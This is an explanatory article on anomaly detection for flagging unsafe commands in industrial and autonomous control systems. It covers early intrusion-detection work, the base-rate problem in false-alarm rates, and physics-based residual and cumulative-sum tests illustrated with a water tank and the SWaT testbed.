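# Anomaly detection for flagging unsafe commands in autonomous and control systems

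## What does it mean to flag an unsafe command as an anomaly?

An anomaly detector is a program that compares what a system does with a model of its normal behavior and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Computer security specialists developed the idea in the 1980s to find intruders on shared computers. Engineers now use it, or propose to use it, to catch dangerous commands in industrial plants, medical devices, vehicles, robots and software agents.

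Anomaly detection is appealing because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. But a detector measures how unusual a command is, while the people who install it care whether the command is unsafe. Many of the method's difficulties come from safe commands that happen to be unusual and unsafe ones that look normal.

### The feedback loop

A control system works in a loop. One example is a water tank two metres tall, with a pipe filling it from above and customers drawing water from below. The tank and its water are the process. A sensor measures the water level once a second. A controller, which may be just a few lines of software, reads the measurement and issues a command that sets how far to open the inlet valve. An actuator, here a motor on the valve, carries out the command. The level changes, and the loop repeats.

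A simple controller for this tank could set the valve to 40% open, plus one percentage point for every centimetre the level is below 1.2 metres, or minus one for every centimetre above. At 1.1 metres, this rule gives 50%. An engineer can read the rule and work out the command for any level, including levels the tank has never reached.

Engineers fit a learned controller to data, such as years of valve settings that human operators chose, or train it by trial and error in a simulator. The result is a large set of numerical parameters instead of a written rule. The controller may run the tank better than the rule does, but nobody can tell by reading the parameters what it will do at 1.9 metres while a water main is bursting, which is a good reason to check its commands separately.

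A command here can be a steering angle, an insulin dose, or a shell instruction (a line of text that a computer's operating system executes). Unlike other computer output, commands change the world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this point in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology, its term for computers that monitor or drive physical equipment. NIST warns of unauthorised changes to commands that could wreck equipment or endanger life, and of false information that leads operators to take the wrong action. It also lists unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds, so the alarm system needs protection too.

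### The parts of a detector

Suppose the water company keeps a month of records from normal running. Whenever the level stood near 1.2 metres, the valve opening averaged 40%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 5 percentage points. A table of the average and standard deviation for each level would serve as a baseline, which is the detector's model of normal behaviour. A baseline can also come from physical laws. For example, the water in the tank must equal what was there before, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out.

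Now the controller commands an opening of 70% at 1.2 metres. That is 30 points, or six standard deviations, from the average, so the anomaly score is six. If the company has set the threshold at four, the detector raises an alarm. A command of 55% would score three and pass. After an alarm, the system may stop the pump, hand the valve to a simpler controller, or send a message to a person.

Two older kinds of check, signatures and fixed limits, do a similar job. A signature is a pattern that matches a known threat, such as the exact sequence of messages an attacker sent to another plant. Signatures work well against recorded threats, but a small change to the attack can be enough to evade them. A fixed limit is a rule such as "never open the inlet when the level is above 1.8 metres". An engineer who understands overflow writes the rule once, and it applies regardless of how common the situation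 is. However, fixed limits only cover hazards that someone has thought of.

An anomaly detector needs only a record or a model of normal operation, not a past attack or a foreseen hazard, but its alarm carries much less information. The operator knows what is wrong when the 1.8-metre limit trips, but knows only that something unusual has happened when the anomaly score reaches six.

### From audit trails to profiles

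The idea goes back to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980), a study for a customer whose computers already kept audit trails, or logs of who had run which job and for how long. The customer collected these logs mostly for accounting. The study's premise was that the same logs could be used to set "normal" ranges for each user, and that a security officer could look at any activity outside those ranges.

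The study illustrates its method with a small example that compares five users' hourly logon counts on two days about twenty days apart. The first day's counts are the baseline. For each user, the study squares the difference between the two days' counts for each hour, then adds up the 24 squares to get an anomaly score. The five users score 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. Depending on the threshold the officer sets, the users who scored 107 and 41 go on a list for a closer look.

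James P. Anderson Co. expected nearly all the exceptional use on such a list to be benign, and advised investigating a user only if the abnormal signs kept recurring. It expected a masquerader, someone using a stolen name and password, to be much easier to catch than a legitimate user who abuses his own access. The masquerader's activity adds to the real owner's and should show up as odd hours or volumes, while the legitimate user may leave no odd pattern. The company doubted that any statistical method could find an employee who prints a few Snoopy calendars or pulls two extra records from a file.

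Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented in 1986 and published in a journal the following year. The model has six components. Subjects, normally users, act on objects such as files, programs and terminals. Audit records log each action, and profiles describe how a subject normally behaves towards an object. When behaviour departs from a profile, the system writes an anomaly record. Activity rules determine what happens next, from updating the profile to reporting a suspected intrusion.

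An audit record in this design has six fields: subject, action, object, any resulting error, resources used, and time. If a user named Smith tries to copy a game into a system library where he lacks write permission, his command produces three records. They show him executing the copy program, reading the game file, and attempting to write to the library, with a violation noted in the last record's error field. Recording each action separately lets the system count violations per user or detect when a user suddenly accesses files that were previously closed to him.

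Denning also considered when to write the record, which matters much more when commands move machinery. A record made after an action finishes can include how much processor time or output the action used, but by then it is too late to step in. She therefore wanted logins and high-risk commands recorded when they were attempted. Similarly, the water company's detector would have to sit between the controller and the valve to hold a command back, because a detector that reads the log afterwards can only report a flood.

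### A profile with numbers

One of Denning's sample profiles tracks how much output Smith's terminal receives in each session, and treats a session as abnormal if it lies more than four standard deviations from his mean. Her formula needs only three running totals, the number of sessions n, the sum of the values, and the sum of their squares:

mean = sum / n

standard deviation = √( sum of squares / (n − 1) − mean² )

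In an invented example, Smith's first five sessions produce 8, 10, 12, 10 and 10 thousand characters. The sum is 50, the mean is 10 and the sum of squares is 508. The formula gives a standard deviation of √(508/4 − 100) = √27, or about 5.2. Four standard deviations come to 20.8, so any session below 30.8 thousand characters counts as normal. A sixth session of 25 thousand characters, two and a half times Smith's average, does not raise an alarm.

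That test is very tolerant because of its formula. The textbook sample variance of these five values is 2, but Denning's expression adds mean²/(n − 1), which here is 25. The extra term shrinks as data accumulate. After 101 sessions with the same mean and scatter, it is 1, the standard deviation is √3, about 1.7, and the normal range is roughly 3 to 17 thousand, so the session of 25 thousand now sets off the alarm. This matches Denning's remark that the intervals start out wide, so that a new user does not trigger a stream of false alarms, and then shrink. Because the wide intervals also make an intruder who arrives in the first week harder to detect, she proposed comparing new users with the profile of a whole group.

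Denning cites Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/d² of values lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. At a threshold of four standard deviations, at most 6.25% of harmless sessions would be flagged. If Smith's output happened to follow a bell curve, the figure would be about one session in 16,000. The threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate.

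A test on one number at a time also misses odd combinations. A valve opening of 45% is ordinary, and a level of 1.9 metres may be ordinary on a quiet night, but the two together are a problem. Denning listed models for such cases. One uses correlations between several measures, another uses the probability of one event following another, and a third uses the timing of events as well as their values. Anomaly detection also included plain rules from the start. Denning kept a model with fixed limits, for instance more than ten password failures in a short period, and the 1980 prototype had absolute limits alongside its statistical test.

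### Unusual and unsafe

Denning hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal the exploitation. The corresponding hypothesis for control systems is that unsafe commands look unusual.

If the hypothesis holds, a detector that flags everything unusual will catch the unsafe commands. The hypothesis does not imply that most unusual commands are unsafe, and neither of the founding texts claimed this. Denning listed innocent causes of strange behaviour, including a change of job, new skills, typing mistakes and software updates. Whether a command is usual is a separate question from whether it is safe, and the tank provides an example of each combination.

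| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The controller opens the valve to 45% with the level slightly below target. No alarm, correctly. | The sensor has stuck at 1.1 metres while the real level is 1.95. The controller commands 50%, as it always does at 1.1. No alarm, and the tank overflows. |
| **Unusual** | The controller shuts the inlet completely for the yearly cleaning. False alarm. | The controller opens the inlet fully at 1.9 metres. True alarm. |

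The overflow in the top right corner should worry an engineer most, because the command scores close to zero and lowering the threshold does not help. A stuck sensor is only one possible cause of such a low score. If operators ran the tank too full for years, a baseline built from those records treats that as normal. Wide variation in normal operation has a similar effect. James P. Anderson Co. noted that if a user's normal hours are every hour of every day, no logon can be out of hours. Likewise, if the valve moves across its whole range in routine operation, no opening will look unusual.

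The analogy with intruders fits an attacker who injects commands into a plant's network, because the attacker, like a masquerader, is a second person whose different habits ought to stand out. It fits poorly when a learned controller makes a dangerous mistake, because the baseline describes that same controller's behavior and the controller is working within its normal authority. This is closer to a legitimate user misusing his access, the harder case in 1980. The hypothesis may still hold for such a controller if its mistakes come mainly in situations unlike its training data, but that is an empirical claim about controllers, and the method's success against stolen passwords is little evidence for it. Distinguishing unsafe commands from unusual ones takes further information, such as the physics of the tank.

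### Two rates and one threshold

Two numbers describe how well a detector does. The detection rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. Both depend on the threshold, and they move together. Imagine a test on the tank with 1,000 harmless commands and 20 unsafe ones, again with invented figures:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms among 1,000 harmless commands | False-positive rate | Alarms among 20 unsafe commands | Detection rate |
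|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5% | 19 | 95% |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 16 | 80% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2% | 12 | 60% |

Raising the threshold from two to four removes 48 of the 50 false alarms but lets seven more unsafe commands through. The right setting depends on how much harm a flood or a needless stop would do, and how often each would happen. It also depends on how rare unsafe commands are in real operation, which determines what share of the alarms will be true (the precision).

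A false-positive rate depends on what counts as a case. The 1% in the middle row is per decision, and this controller makes one decision a second, which works out to 36 false alarms an hour. If an engineer instead counted each eight-hour shift as one case, the same detector's false-positive rate would be close to 100%, because nearly every harmless shift would contain at least one alarm.

The number of tests per case also affects how often harmless cases are flagged. The 1980 prototype reported any session in which a measure was more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean. James P. Anderson Co. described such values as lying in the "five percent range", but for a bell curve the figure is about 1%. However, the design set limits for four measures per session (processor time, input and output operations, connection time and characters sent), and one measure outside its limits was enough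 for a report. Four independent tests at 1% each would flag about 4% of harmless sessions, so the stated 5% was nearly right for the session as a whole, apparently by accident.

A single threshold determines both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so a tester has to measure both at the same setting. NIST (2003) gave this warning about intrusion detectors, which their owners can tune to favour either catching attacks or limiting false alarms. On the figures above, a seller could truthfully report a detection rate of 95% and, from a test at another setting, a false-positive rate of 0.2%, even though no single setting would give a buyer both.

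## Why are most alarms false even when the false-positive rate is low?

When unsafe cases are very rare, even a small error rate on the far more numerous harmless cases produces more false alarms than there are unsafe cases. A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are unsafe.

### The arithmetic of precision

Suppose a detector examines N cases with base rate b, and has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f. The N × b unsafe cases produce N × b × d true alarms. The N × (1 − b) harmless cases produce N × (1 − b) × f false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

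precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of an alarm given danger into the probability of danger given an alarm. Stefan Axelsson introduces it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a far higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of the same fallacy in systems that search images of structures for damage.

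### Two intrusions a day

Axelsson's main example is a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records into "events" of ten gives the same base rate, with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

| False-positive rate per event | False alarms per day | Precision, 100% detection | Precision, 70% detection |
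|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The top row can be checked by counting, since a perfect detector would raise two true alarms and one false alarm a day. (The 1999 text prints this precision as "0.66%", which is a slip, because the same sentence refers to about two thirds of all alarms.) Improving detection from 70% to 100% raises precision by only about eight percentage points, while a tenfold increase in the false-positive rate lowers it by fifty.

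The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Every result that Axelsson classed as anomaly detection had a rate at least ten times too high. Across all types of detector, several had rates 10 to 1,000 times the target, at which between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be true. A few came close to the target, including a statistical model of the order in which programs make system calls. Axelsson left open how well such results would hold in real use.

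He admits that his base rate is a guess. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the precision in the top row. But he did establish that the false-positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate for even half the alarms to be true.

### Ten commands a second

The ratio of false to true alarms is much higher for a fast controller. One that issues 10 commands a second issues 36,000 an hour and 36 million in 1,000 hours. Suppose one of those 36 million is unsafe, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per command. Over the 1,000 hours, it will raise an average of 36,000 false alarms (36 an hour) and 0.99 true alarms. Its precision is 0.99 / 36,000.99, or roughly 0.003%.

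For half of its alarms to be true, the detector can raise only 0.99 false alarms per 36 million commands, a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100 million. For nine in ten to be true, the rate has to be about 3 in a billion. If the controller were much worse and issued one unsafe command every hour, precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate would rise to only 2.7%.

The same calculation is simpler in alarms per hour:

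precision = true alarms per hour / (true alarms per hour + false alarms per hour)

If a detector catches one unsafe command every 1,010 hours, it must average about 1,010 hours between false alarms for half of its alarms to be real, however often the controller issues commands. This is a good reason to specify the mean time between false alarms when designing a detector.

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Here, it raises the chance that a given command is unsafe roughly a thousandfold, from 1 in 36 million to about 1 in 36,000. Whether that justifies a response depends on how disruptive the response is and how bad the accident would be. A short extra check might be worthwhile, but an emergency stop every 100 seconds would make most machines useless.

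Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, can be high even when most alarms are false. A detector that never raises an alarm would be 99.998% accurate on Axelsson's records. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) rejects accuracy as a measure because it mostly reflects harmless traffic that was correctly ignored, which has no value to a defender.

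### When alarms come in bursts

The calculation so far counts every flagged command as a separate alarm. The alarms average 36 an hour regardless of their spacing, but the spacing matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond.

Successive commands are rarely independent. A steering command usually differs little from the one a tenth of a second earlier, and the conditions that make one unusual tend to last. If glare from low sun affects a camera for ten seconds, the detector may flag 100 commands in a row. With bursts of that length, an average of 36 flagged commands an hour means one burst every 2.8 hours. If the bursts arrive at random, about 70% of hours pass without an alarm, whereas almost no hour would if the alarms were independent.

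Counting bursts also improves the precision a hundredfold, but it is still poor. In 1,000 hours there are 360 false bursts and one unsafe command, so about 0.3% of the incidents are real.

Industrial data provide some evidence of such overlap. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019), the models for the various parts of a plant produced 67 false positives, but many coincided in time and only 20 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Some of the 20 were counted as false even though they were responses to an attack on a neighbouring part of the process, or alarms that continued long after an attack.

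Bursts also complicate Erbacher's update of Axelsson's argument. He takes a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (small units of network data) an hour. If 0.37% of packets raise false alarms, analysts face about 442,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. But one odd connection can contain thousands of packets, and an analyst would presumably dismiss them together. Erbacher acknowledges this reply but objects that nobody has validated it. His figure is best read as the workload if analysts handled every alarm separately.

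A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged decisions in a row. If false positives were independent, requiring three in a row would cut a rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a billion and nearly eliminate the base-rate problem. But if they come in bursts of 100, the rule removes almost none of them, because every burst still triggers an alarm. The rule can also suppress the alarm for a single dangerous command. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes a similar trade-off on operators' alert panels, where adjusting the alarm's persistence threshold handles many false alarms but may suppress a true one that occurs only once.

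Misses also cluster. A detector with a 50% chance of catching each of 100 consecutive unsafe commands would almost certainly catch at least one if each detection were independent of the others. But if all 100 commands come from the same stuck sensor and look equally normal, the detector may miss every one.

### Converting between rates

Multiplying a false-positive rate by the number of harmless cases per hour gives the false alarms per hour, and the inverse of that is the mean time between them:

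| What counts as one case | Cases per hour | False alarms per hour at 0.1% | Mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command, 10 per second | 36,000 | 36 | 100 seconds |
| A command, 1 per second | 3,600 | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
| A sensor sample, 1 every 30 seconds | 120 | 0.12 | 8.3 hours |
| A ten-minute robot task | 6 | 0.006 | 167 hours |
| An eight-hour shift | 0.125 | 0.000125 | 8,000 hours |

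The third row uses the sampling interval from *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), which compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. At 2,880 samples a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. The controller with ten commands a second would get 864 a day at 0.1%. Even within Blakely's test, the same false-positive rate gives different daily counts for different detectors, because one neural network produced one score for every 20 from other detectors.

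Converting a rate per command into a rate per rollout (one complete attempt at a task) takes another step. If a harmless rollout has m commands and false positives are independent, the share of rollouts with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

A 30-second rollout at 10 commands a second has m = 300 commands. If false positives are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per command means that 26% of rollouts have at least one false alarm. Without independence, that share can be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the false positives fall in rollouts where every command is flagged, to 30%, if no rollout has more than one.

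Suppose a competing detector has a false-positive rate of 5% per rollout. If errors are independent, it is about five times better than the first detector, because it disturbs 5% of rollouts instead of 26%, even though its published rate is fifty times higher than 0.1%. But if the first detector's false positives come in bursts of 100, they disturb fewer than 1% of rollouts, and the first detector is better. The published rates alone are not enough to compare the two. A tester also needs the times of the alarms, a rule for merging those that belong to one incident, and the length of the rollouts.

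Detection rates also need careful interpretation. Blakely reports the share of disturbed samples that a detector flags, and notes that this differs from the share of disturbances it catches. A detector that flags a tenth of the samples in an hour-long disturbance still raises 12 alarms, which may be enough to catch it.

The term "false alarm rate" causes further confusion. Erbacher found papers that used it for the false-positive rate, for the share of alarms that are false, and even for the share of attacks that the detector missed. For the controller with 10 commands a second, these three rates would be 0.1%, 99.997% and 1%. He also found a survey that compared such figures as if they measured the same thing.

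### From computer networks to machines

The rarity of attacks is only part of the reason network owners avoided learned anomaly detectors. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why working intrusion detection systems rarely used machine learning, despite years of research and its success in other fields. The reasons it gives include the serious consequences of errors, the variability of normal traffic, the difficulty of telling what an alarm means, and the lack of good test data. The paper is about networks, and some of these four reasons apply better than others to physical controllers.

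Errors can have serious consequences in control systems, as they can in intrusion detection. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false intrusion alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. In a control system, a missed unsafe command can injure someone, and an automatic response to a false alarm can also do damage. *SoK*, a 2023 review of research on industrial intrusion detection by Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, warns that simply blocking suspicious traffic in a plant may cause more harm than the suspected attack.

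The best argument that control systems differ from office systems is that their behaviour varies less. *Using Model-based Intrusion Detection for SCADA Networks* (Cheung, Dutertre and colleagues, 2006) argues that industrial control networks suit this kind of monitoring better because they tend to have fixed layouts, regular traffic and few applications. *Communication Pattern Anomaly Detection* makes the same contrast with office systems, whose behaviour varies so much that detectors raise alarms on harmless oddities and miss attacks that recur often enough to look normal.

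The reply is sound for a plant in steady operation, and it is stronger if we count incidents instead of commands. Suppose a very regular machine runs all year at 10 commands a second and departs from its routine only for one hour of maintenance. If the detector flags every command in that hour and no other harmless ones, it produces 36,000 false positives. With one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and 99% detection, there are about nine true alarms a year, so the precision per command is only 0.02%. But the maintenance hour counts as one incident, so nine of the year's ten flagged incidents are real, a proportion an operator could work with.

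However, few machines are so regular. In the real facility that Blakely studied, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady operation and none were startup, shutdown or trouble, so the record provides little evidence about the periods when a plant behaves most unusually. Legitimate changes to hardware or software also make an old baseline wrong, and *DAICS* (2020), a detector for industrial plants, relies on a technician to recognise the resulting false alarms and start an update. The regularity argument is even weaker for a car in traffic or a robot in a kitchen, whose surroundings vary at least as much as an office network.

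Alarms are somewhat easier to interpret in control systems than in computer networks, because an overflowing tank is plainly bad, whereas network owners can disagree about whether an unusual file transfer is a violation. Lamberts and colleagues describe a detector that learns rules which always hold in normal operation, for instance that the water level is below its maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. When such a rule is broken, an engineer knows where to look. She learns much less from an anomaly score based on many sensor readings, and she still has to work out whether the cause is a fault, an attack or maintenance.

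Poor test data is at least as serious a problem for machines. Lamberts and colleagues examined 609 papers and found that they used an average of 1.3 datasets each. Plant operators rarely share recordings, and the common public datasets cover particular industries and a small subset of possible attacks. The labels can also be wrong. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that operators often label a fault only once its effects become measurable or an inspection finds it, so a correct detection before then counts as a false positive.

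When *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) surveyed authors of security papers, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy was common in the field, and 92% said the same of evaluations done only in the lab.

In Blakely's preprint, detection rates could fall sharply between a simulator and a real facility. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best neural detector flagged every sample of a drifting sensor on the simulator but only 10% on the real facility. The best of the older statistical detectors flagged every drift sample in both places, but its detection rate for an artificial oscillation in flow fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the real facility. The two processes differ in other ways besides one being simulated, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The thresholds were also set on the detectors' training data, so the actual false-positive rates may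 be higher than 0.1%.

A plant owner can at least record harmless operation on the actual machine, but it takes a long time to confirm the very low false-alarm rates that the base-rate argument requires. If false alarms occur independently, a tester needs about 3,000 hours without one to be 95% confident that they average no more than one per 1,000 hours. That is four months of continuous running, during which neither the machine nor the detector should change.

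## How is a command checked against the physics of the process?

Most commands to a machine have a physical effect that an engineer can calculate. If a controller opens the inlet valve of a water tank, the level should rise by a known amount. A monitor can predict the next measurement from the current state and the command, then subtract the prediction from the real measurement. The difference is called the residual. A large residual means something is wrong with the valve, the sensor, the controller or the prediction.

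Engineers used residuals to find broken equipment long before anyone used them to detect attacks. In *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) trace this fault-detection work back more than four decades and say its inventors had accidents and random faults in mind.

### From a command to a residual

Suppose the two-metre tank has a base area of 2 square metres, its inlet delivers 20 litres a second when fully open, and a flow meter shows customers drawing 8 litres a second. At an opening of 50%, 10 litres flow in and 8 flow out. The extra 2 litres spread over the base and raise the level by 1 millimetre a second. The rule is:

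next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / base area

This is a small case of the linear state-space model, which control engineers use for many kinds of process:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + ε(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k) + e(k)

Here x(k) is the state of the process at time step k, u(k) holds the commands and other known inputs, and y(k) holds the measurements. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B how the inputs change it, and C how the state appears in the measurements. D describes any instant effect of the inputs on the measurements. It is usually zero because a command takes at least one step to act. ε is random disturbances, and e is sensor noise. For the tank, x is the level, u holds the inflow and outflow, A and C are both 1, and B holds 1/area and −1/area.

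The monitor estimates the current state from the latest measurements and inputs, then applies the equations without the noise terms to predict the next measurement, ŷ(k+1). When the real measurement, y(k+1), arrives, the monitor computes the residual, r(k+1) = y(k+1) − ŷ(k+1).

An engineer can write down the matrices for a tank from physics. For a more complicated process, she can fit them to recorded commands and measurements, which is called system identification. If she has only the sensor readings, she can fit an autoregressive model, which predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last few. This model leaves out the commands, so she can't use it to check directly whether a command had its proper effect.

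### Two ways to test a residual

The single-step test raises an alarm whenever one residual is too large, that is, when |r(k)| ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ), starting from S = 0

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold τ, and then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so S keeps falling back to zero in normal operation but climbs when a small error persists.

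Suppose the tank's normal residuals average 0.4 mm in size. The single-step threshold is 2 mm, the allowance is 0.6 mm, and the cumulative threshold is 4 mm. The valve is about 50% open, and the level sensor sticks at 1,100 mm just after the second reading.

| Second | Predicted level (mm) | Measured level (mm) | Residual (mm) | S after the reading (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,099.0 | 1,099.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
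| 2 | 1,100.3 | 1,100.0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,101.0 | 1,100.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1,101.0 | 1,100.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,101.0 | 1,100.0 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 1,101.0 | 1,100.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 1,101.0 | 1,100.0 | −1.0 | 4.4 (alarm) |

The single-step test never raises an alarm because no residual reaches 2 mm. The cumulative test raises one eleven seconds after the sensor sticks, about fifteen minutes before the tank would overflow. A profile of usual valve openings would miss this fault.

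The test can miss a stuck sensor, though. If inflow equaled outflow when the sensor stuck, the model would predict no change, the reading would not change, and the residual would be zero. The allowance can also become too small as the equipment ages. If a worn valve raised the average residual from 0.4 to 0.7 mm, S would climb by 0.1 mm a second in normal operation and set off a false alarm about every 40 seconds.

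A small residual also does not mean the command was safe. If a faulty controller opens the inlet fully at 1.9 metres, the water rises 6 mm a second, as predicted, so the residual stays near zero even as the water reaches the rim 17 seconds later. Urbina and colleagues describe two other checks that could catch this. One recomputes the command with a second copy of the control algorithm, and the other uses the model to predict whether the process is about to break a safety limit. Residuals are better suited to finding commands altered on the way to the machine, actuators that did not carry out a command, and sensors that give false readings.

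### The pump that ignored "off"

The same team tried both tests on real equipment in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). Their testbed was SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. One stage controls the water's pH by adding hydrochloric acid. Its controller turns the acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the water damages filter membranes and pipes.

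The acid takes time to work, so the team's first model included a delay. It predicted that the pH would fall by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the pump switched on, and rise by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switched off. The team set the thresholds so that both tests had a false-alarm probability of 0.01.

In one attack, the team sent the controller a false high pH reading, which kept the acid pump running. Both tests raised an alarm. In another, the pump stayed on despite "off" commands but reported that it had switched off, and only the cumulative test detected the attack.

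The result favours the cumulative test, although a false-alarm probability of 0.01 per reading would still produce 36 false alarms an hour at one reading a second.

### Damage instead of detection rate

The cumulative test detected every attack the team had launched up to that point. None of those attacks had been designed to avoid it, so the team did not take this as proof of a good detector. An attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold can choose false readings that always stay just below the threshold.

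Testers usually compare detectors with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. This comparison works only if the attacks stay the same when the threshold changes. If an attacker adapts to each new threshold, the detection rate is zero at every threshold, and the curve cannot distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

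Staying hidden still restricts the attacker, because the false readings have to stay close to what the physics predicts. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, and plot this against the mean time between false alarms. A detector is better if it lets the attacker push the process less for the same mean time between false alarms.

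The tank example shows why the two tests differ so much on this measure. Under the single-step test, an attacker can shift the reported level by just under 2 mm every second, indefinitely. Under the cumulative test, he can shift it by 4.6 mm once, which brings S to its threshold, and after that by only the allowance of 0.6 mm a second. After ten minutes, the real level could be 1.2 metres above the reported one under the single-step test and 36 centimetres above it under the cumulative test. These figures leave out noise. The cumulative test only slows the attacker down, but that gives an operator time to notice the flood some other way.

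To estimate the mean time between false alarms, the team ran the detector on normal operation and divided the length of the run by the number of alarms. They preferred this figure to a false-positive rate because a low rate can be misleading when attacks are rare, and because a cumulative test can wait for more evidence and so does not make a separate decision at every reading.

The mean time between false alarms depends very strongly on the threshold. Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, use a standard approximation for a cumulative test that adds up residuals with their signs instead of their sizes. With σ for the standard deviation of the residual, it is:

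mean steps between false alarms ≈ σ² × (e^(2G) − 1 − 2G) / (2δ²), where G = δτ/σ² + 1.166·δ/σ

With an allowance of half a standard deviation and one reading a second, a threshold of 4σ gives 338 steps between false alarms, or less than six minutes. A threshold of 8σ gives about 19,000 steps, or more than five hours. Testing for errors in both directions roughly halves these times. In a numerical example by Anand and colleagues, the possible damage grew in proportion to the threshold, so doubling the threshold would double the damage but make false alarms more than fifty times rarer. The formula assumes that residuals are independent and follow a bell curve, so a plant whose residuals drift or come in bursts will have more false alarms than it predicts.

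### Eight false alarms a day from one tank

Urbina and colleagues applied their measure to a SWaT tank that overflows at 1.1 metres. The controller closes the inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 metres, so an attacker has to hide 30 centimetres of water to cause a spill. The team modelled the tank with the water-balance equation above, in one-second steps, and set the allowance δ at 0.002. They ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average.

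With the single-step test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a threshold that produced a false alarm every 170 minutes on average, a rate the team considered tolerable.

With a mean of 170 minutes between false alarms, one tank produces about eight a day. Twenty similar tanks would produce about 170 a day, which many control rooms would find hard to tolerate. The 170-minute estimate is very rough because the attack-free run lasted only eight hours and contained about three false alarms. If false alarms arrive at random, three in eight hours is compatible with a true mean of anywhere from about 55 minutes to 13 hours.

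Detection worked less well at the acidity stage, where the chemistry is far from linear. With a linear model fitted to the data, an attacker could push the pH below 5 within four minutes without being detected. The same attack took more than five minutes against the most detailed nonlinear model. But the team plotted this comparison only for mean times between false alarms of about two minutes or less, which means at least 30 false alarms an hour.

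They also recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large American water utility with over 100 controllers. In the recording, 91.5% of the signals never changed, 5.3% switched between discrete values and 3.2% varied continuously. The team fitted autoregressive models to the continuous signals and calculated what an undetected attacker could do in ten minutes. The cumulative test again limited the damage better than the single-step test. Adding a second, closely correlated signal to the model reduced the damage further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

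The team points out that real recordings are the best source for false-alarm times, since a testbed is smaller and a simulation is less representative. But their utility results only cover mean times between false alarms of up to 1,000 seconds, and even at 1,000 seconds a single signal would produce about 86 false alarms a day. The results are good evidence that the cumulative test is better than the single-step test, but they don't show that either would be usable at the utility.

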